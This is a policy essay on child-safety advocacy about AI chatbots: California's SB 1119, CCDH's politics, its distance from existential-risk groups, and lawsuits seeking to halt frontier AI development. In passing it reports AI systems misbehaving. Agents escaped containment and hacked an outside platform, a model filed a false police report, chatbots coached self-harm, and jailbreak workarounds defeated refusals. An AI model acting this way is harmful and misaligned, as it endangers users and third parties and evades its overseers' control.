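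In March a broader coalition asked OpenAI to withdraw the initiative. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that had signed both 2025 documents with Common Sense Media, complained that the initiative offered too narrow a set of protections and limited families' ability to sue. The coalition told OpenAI that "a company with this record does not get to write the rules". EPIC's announcement names no other signatories, so it does not show whether CCDH or any of the other four groups signed.

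Meanwhile, lawmakers had started on a replacement for AB 1064. Padilla and Assemblymembers Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks wrote SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes the bill as an attempt to build on the initiative's framework. This comparison uses the critics' account of the initiative and the version of the bill the committee considered on 1 July.

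| | Joint ballot measure | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to mental health | Only where it led to significant physical injury | Severe and foreseeable psychological or emotional harm |
| Who could sue under it | The attorney general | Public prosecutors, harmed children and their parents |
| Largest penalty | $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if wilful | $5,000 per child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one |
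| Punitive damages | No | Yes |
| Alerts to a linked parent | "Timely", once the system determined that the child "will" suffer severe harm | Within 12 hours, where there is a substantial risk of harm |
| Audit reports | Confidential | Confidential |
| Later changes | Two-thirds of the Legislature | An ordinary bill |

The critics got most of what they had asked for, including a right for families to sue, but not public audits. CITED, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition, all signatories of the February letter, supported the bill. Children Now, another signatory, also supported it but wanted it strengthened, and the Children's Advocacy Institute made its support conditional on amendments. The California Chamber of Commerce led a group of trade associations that opposed the bill unless lawmakers reduced the burden on companies.

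OpenAI broke with those associations and strongly supported SB 1119 in a letter to Newsom on 28 August (OpenAI, 2026). It presented the bill as a continuation of its "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act". The July version required chatbots to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed otherwise. In the letter, OpenAI praised lawmakers for preserving "responsible uses of memory", which suggests that they had softened this rule, possibly as a concession to the company.

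Newsom signed the bill on 10 September. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that the law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act can face legal liability. The July version of the bill set default limits of one hour per conversation and two hours a day, which parents could change. These limits address the months-long conversations described in the families' lawsuits.

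Common Sense Media deserves some credit. OpenAI opposed AB 1064 in 2025 but a year later endorsed a law with audits and a right to sue, and the joint measure may have made it awkward for the company not to. But the deal was probably not essential. The Senate committee's staff traced SB 1119 to meetings lawmakers held in response to the veto, and Newsom had already promised in his veto message to work on a new bill. The groups that refused the compromise also deserve much of the credit for the provisions in the law that the joint measure lacked. If they had accepted the compromise, lawmakers would have had less reason to restore the right to sue.

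Common Sense Media remained critical of OpenAI after the deal, and its institute gave ChatGPT's teenage mode an "Unacceptable Risk" rating four weeks after Newsom signed the law. But the deal hurt the group's standing among its allies. It had sponsored AB 1064, but it had no formal role in the successor bill, SB 1119, which had no outside sponsor.

SB 1119 could also help CCDH, regardless of its view of the initiative. The July version required companies to let outsiders report safety incidents and see other people's reports. CCDH's researchers in Dublin could show that OpenAI had ignored 19 of their 20 reports, but they could not see what happened to anyone else's.

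### Conservative allies and the charge of censorship

Child safety brings together groups that agree on little else. Fairplay's *Over 80 organizations call on Meta to stop harming kids* (2025) lists Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, among the leading signatories of the letter to Meta. It also notes that a Republican and a Democratic senator had jointly made a similar demand. This breadth is useful in Washington, where a company can easily dismiss a complaint that comes only from one party's allies.

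Conservatives have since formed their own group as well, the Alliance for a Better Future. It started in March 2026 with members including the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which had also signed the letter to Meta. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* reported that the Alliance planned to spend at least $10 million that year on lobbying and advertising. Its chief executive, Janet Kelly, accused technology companies of trying to win "regulatory and legal amnesty" in Washington while eliminating state protections. The Alliance therefore shares an interest with California's child-safety groups in opposing federal preemption, which could undo a law like SB 1119.

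CCDH would be an awkward partner for these conservatives. Its boycotts had targeted right-wing news sites, and it had already clashed with Republicans in Congress. The dispute escalated in December 2025, when the State Department imposed a visa sanction on Imran Ahmed. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused him of leading "organized efforts to coerce American platforms to censor" and suppress American opinions. Ahmed sued, and a federal judge temporarily barred officials from arresting or detaining him.

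On 8 September 2026 another judge, Loretta Preska, dismissed the suit because a recent appeal ruling had left her without jurisdiction. She did not decide whether the government had violated Ahmed's rights. According to CCDH, she wrote that he "very well may have valid causes of action" and observed that the Secretary of State had, "without a hint of irony", sought to protect free expression by making Ahmed deportable for his advocacy. CCDH asked her to extend the order protecting him from detention.

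Ahmed answers the accusation by saying that "transparency and accountability are not censorship". He says the First Amendment protects CCDH's research and advocacy, and that the government is punishing him for criticising powerful companies.

Rubio's charge has some basis. CCDH asked platforms to remove particular people and tried to deprive publications of income because of what they published. Someone who values open debate can reasonably object to that. But Facebook and the advertisers could refuse, and persuading a company to drop a speaker is itself a form of speech. The claim of coercion would be stronger if CCDH had worked through officials who threatened the platforms, a possibility the House Judiciary Committee set out to investigate in 2023. Rubio's charge fits the chatbot research poorly, because CCDH is not trying to silence any American's opinion when it asks OpenAI to stop ChatGPT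 from giving a 13-year-old a plan for self-harm.

The lists of signatories offer only limited support for inferring that this hostility explains CCDH's absence from the joint letters. The sanction cannot explain the missing signatures of 2025, because it came six months after the therapy-chatbot complaint. The older quarrels might explain why CCDH did not join the Heritage Foundation in signing the letter to Meta. However, CCDH also did not sign the therapy-chatbot complaint, whose signatories were mostly consumer, labour, privacy and disability groups with no evident reason to avoid it. The Tech Transparency Project signed neither document, though it had no comparable dispute with the government.

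A simpler explanation is that CCDH and the Tech Transparency Project mainly publish investigations under their own names, and neither was prominent on companion chatbots in early 2025. Politics may matter more now. An organiser seeking Republican votes for a federal bill has reason to hesitate before inviting CCDH while a Republican administration is trying to deport its chief executive.

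## How far CCDH stands from the existential-risk community

### Two meanings of "AI safety"

For CCDH and Tech Justice Law, an AI product is unsafe if it injures its users or helps them injure someone else. Imran Ahmed's testimony to the New York City Council relied on CCDH's tests of existing chatbots, and Newsroom America reported that it supported AI safety measures. CCDH also invites supporters to join a movement for "social media and AI safety", and mentions its work exposing chatbots that push self-harm content to teenagers. Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* page covers lawsuits, including one by parents who blame ChatGPT's medical advice for their son's fatal overdose.

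Existential-risk researchers usually use "AI safety" in a different sense, to mean whether people can keep control of systems more capable than themselves. Much of their technical work is on alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals that people intend. The hardest case is superintelligence, an AI that would exceed humans at nearly every mental task. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) sets out the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland does not expect researchers to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence within a year or two, even with AI speeding up their work.

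Unlike Lifland, who thinks the companies lack the knowledge to prevent harm, CCDH thinks they lack the will. On its petition page, *AI Platforms Must Stop Harming People*, CCDH writes that the "safeguards to stop this already exist" and accuses companies of choosing speed and profit over safety.

Both could be right, because they are talking about different tasks. A company's models can do well on tests like CCDH's and still do things nobody asked for. Claude's refusals in *Killer Apps* showed that a company can train a chatbot to refuse to help someone plan an attack. But an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, one of several incidents in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

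CCDH's own results also suggest that existing safeguards are not very robust. In *Safety Not Found*, workarounds defeated most of ChatGPT's initial refusals. OpenAI may have put too little effort into the problem, as CCDH would argue. Current training methods may also leave gaps however hard a company tries, which is closer to what existential-risk researchers believe.

### Different remedies

If companies already know how to prevent an injury, the law only needs to make them do it. CCDH therefore asks for safety by design, transparency and accountability to regulators. Florida made similar demands in court when it sued OpenAI in June 2026. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the state asked the court to find that OpenAI had breached its duty of care to consumers and that its marketing and sale of ChatGPT were a public nuisance. It also wanted to stop OpenAI from collecting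 children's data without notice. OpenAI could meet demands like these and still train more powerful models.

If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, companies will not learn how just because they face penalties for failing. Liability also works badly for very large disasters, because the damage can exceed what a company and its insurers can pay. According to the complaint, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

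People who take this view mostly want to gain time for alignment research. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, wants an outright ban on superintelligent AI (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

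Some people who worry about catastrophe oppose a pause. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about one in four. But he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. He prefers to "pace the frontier" by slowing work on the most capable models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that this is needed, according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* (2026). Someone can therefore share the existential-risk community's fears and still run a company that CCDH accuses of putting profit first.

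### CCDH's silence and AlgorithmWatch's position

CCDH and Ahmed appear to have said nothing publicly about human extinction, superintelligence or a pause in AI development. Their silence does not imply opposition. A likely reason for it is that CCDH's persona tests work on chatbots that children can use today but can reveal little about models that nobody has built.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 does not show CCDH's position either, because its signatories signed as individuals. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, organised the statement, which calls for superintelligence to be prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. Signatories ranged from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to Prince Harry.

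AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy group, also concentrates on present harms. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp wrote that the group takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the outsized attention given to superintelligence. They particularly criticise longtermism, which they describe as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. On this view, even a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out a practically unlimited number of future lives outweighs any injury to people alive now. Müller and Spielkamp argue that such probabilities are personal judgements presented as measurements, and that the calculation leaves no room for rights.

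This is a good objection to arguments that depend on counting future generations, but many arguments about AI risk don't depend on that. A former Anthropic researcher warned in 2026 that the company was racing to build technology that "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Even a few percent chance of that would matter enormously to people alive today, including the teenagers CCDH wants to protect. The dispute would then be about whether the estimate is sound, which AlgorithmWatch also doubts.

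Müller and Spielkamp go further and say that genuine dialogue is impossible while longtermist methods dominate. The contacts between the two communities suggest this is too pessimistic, because groups can support the same rule without agreeing on how to value the future.

### Where the two communities meet

CCDH held a webinar on 14 September 2026 about ChatGPT and the EU's Digital Services Act. The EU had designated ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine", a category for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The act requires such services to assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to children, and to undergo independent audits every year. CCDH's *Regulating ChatGPT Under the DSA* (2026) lists European Commission officials as speakers, along with Amy King of CCDH, who was to present its research on chatbots. The other listed speakers were Patrick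 Birken of The Future Society and Nicoleta Prutean of the Centre for Future Generations, two organisations that work on governing advanced AI.

The webinar shows that CCDH is willing to appear alongside people who study more capable systems, but not that they agreed about superintelligence. The webinar's subject was much closer to CCDH's usual work. The audits examine a service that Europeans already use, while a separate law, the EU's AI Act, covers the risk of losing control of the most capable models.

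Encode works in both camps. It signed the 2025 letter to Meta about companion chatbots and co-sponsored two California bills on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Governor Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the milder SB 53 in 2025.

Opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws also brings the two communities together. In April 2026 the Tech Oversight Project, a technology watchdog, and 13 other organisations wrote to Democratic members of Congress endorsed by Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections). The Tech Oversight Project's *COALITION LETTER* (2026) describes the signatories as including both children's safety and AI safety organisations. They asked the members to disavow the endorsement, partly because the super PAC wanted to block state AI laws that protect children. Preemption could also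 remove a state law on catastrophic risk, such as SB 53.

The Center for Humane Technology is the closest of the five groups to the existential-risk community. Its founders, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The center later advised the lawyers in the Garcia and Raine cases. In April 2025, between the filing of those two suits, Harris called the way companies were developing AI "insane", and Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* applied the same description to OpenAI. Harris's argument about incentives applies to both existential risk and child safety.

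There is less evidence of shared funding. Müller and Spielkamp report that Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, has put $336 million into AI safety research focused on alignment. None of CCDH's known funders is primarily an existential-risk funder, but the list is incomplete, so a shared funder remains possible.

### Whether child safety helps with larger risks

A month after Newsom vetoed AB 1064, Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* argued that popular rules to protect children could lead to broader ones. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media said the original version of AB 1064 would have required a safety audit of AI products, which he compared to crash-testing a child's car seat before it goes on sale. He also said that concern for children had brought safety into a debate that had been mostly about beating China.

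How far this argument holds depends on the rule.

| Rule | Effect on a 13-year-old user | Effect on the risk of losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on companion chatbots for minors | Removes these chatbots, if age checks work | Almost none |
| Testing for harm to children before release | Could catch many of the failures that CCDH finds | Small, though regulators would gain experience and access |
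| Testing for dangerous abilities before release | Small, except where the tests cover help with violence | Could reveal hacking or deception, if the testing itself is secure |
| Limits on training | None on chatbots already on sale | Potentially large, if other countries also comply |

A ban leaves the underlying model unchanged, and the company can still sell it to adults. Transformer concedes that such a ban does little for adults and even less for wider problems. Sonia Livingstone, a psychologist at the London School of Economics, prefers safety by design because it can also cover dangers nobody has thought of yet. She points out that adults are just as vulnerable to chatbots' flattery and manipulation.

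Mandatory testing is more useful to both communities because a government that required it would need testers, access to models and the power to delay a launch. Once it had these for self-harm tests, it could add tests for hacking or weapons. CCDH already does something similar on a small scale when it checks whether chatbots will help plan a bombing.

But the car-seat comparison does not fit the most capable systems. Unlike a car seat awaiting its crash test, they may do damage during development, and a test just before release would come too late to prevent it. According to the November complaint, hundreds of AI agents escaped their protected environments within OpenAI in July 2026 and hacked an outside platform, and OpenAI did not notice for days.

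Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2024, worries about a patchwork of laws that address different risks in different ways. One state might require alerts to parents and another ban companion chatbots, while nobody checks how a company secures its most capable models. He would prefer federal rules on transparency and auditing that also cover risks to children. Such rules would be more uniform, but their details matter a great deal to the child-safety groups. California could keep Adam's Law if the federal law set only a minimum, but children there could end up with weaker protection if it replaced state laws.

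### Whether extinction is a distraction

Some critics think that talk of extinction makes it harder to deal with present harms. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made this argument in 2023, after leading AI scientists called for extinction risk to be a global priority. They argued that governments can pass only so many laws, and that funders and researchers also have limited resources. Work on a rogue superintelligence, which they considered extremely unlikely, would therefore take time away from addressing surveillance, disinformation and the effects of AI on workers. They also warned that rules written for a future superintelligence could interfere with present goals. For example, restricting the open release of models might make AI less transparent and strengthen monopolies.

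Others are more suspicious of the companies' motives. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises technology leaders for claiming that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can keep people safe from it. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out the harms of data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

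Warnings about existential risk do not seem to distract the public from AI's immediate harms. In experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. This is good evidence about readers, but it does not show how legislators spend their time or how foundations spend their money.

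California offers some evidence about legislators. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, within about two weeks of each other. There is no sign that SB 53 replaced AB 1064.

The distraction argument is stronger when applied to money and research, because a grant for alignment cannot also pay for a study of teenagers and chatbots. It is a weaker reason to dismiss existential risk, since a risk can be real even if an executive exaggerates it for selfish reasons. Richards and colleagues also wrote before AI agents had started attacking outside systems. Those attacks did not threaten extinction, but they make loss of control at least partly a present harm.

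### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing more advanced models. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) lists the plaintiffs as Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Alliance for Secure AI and Heat Initiative, a child-safety group. CCDH and the four groups closest to it are not plaintiffs.

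The case uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows private groups to seek a court order against unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- developing superintelligence or artificial general intelligence, which would roughly match humans across most mental tasks
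- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

To sue under this law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property. The four nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the companies' models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar loss in 2023, so this part of the case is plausible.

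The plaintiffs' best evidence is the hacking, because it has already happened and involved breaking into other people's property. Their evidence of future catastrophe relies heavily on executives' statements. Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime, sounds at least half like a joke. Anthropic's warning to investors about insurance deserves more weight, since a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. Even so, a judge could easily order better security after a hack without concluding that all further development must stop.

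Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have filed an antitrust suit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. A company could therefore be sued both for developing AI too fast and for agreeing with its rivals to slow down.

Public Citizen's example shows that a group doing work much like CCDH's can take up existential risk without giving up its work on present harms. In October 2025 it published a model state law to protect children from manipulative chatbots. By August 2026 it was also warning about AI systems that had breached security barriers and attacked other companies.

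Some states have made the same move in their lawsuits. Florida's case began with claims about school shooters, self-harm and addicted children. In September the state also asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026). OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. In October eight more states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values.

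These cases give Transformer's argument its best support so far, because concern about children has helped bring proposed limits on AI development before a court. But the injuries do not obviously justify the orders the states want. To justify a ban on self-improving models, a state would need evidence about what those models might do, which tests like CCDH's cannot supply.
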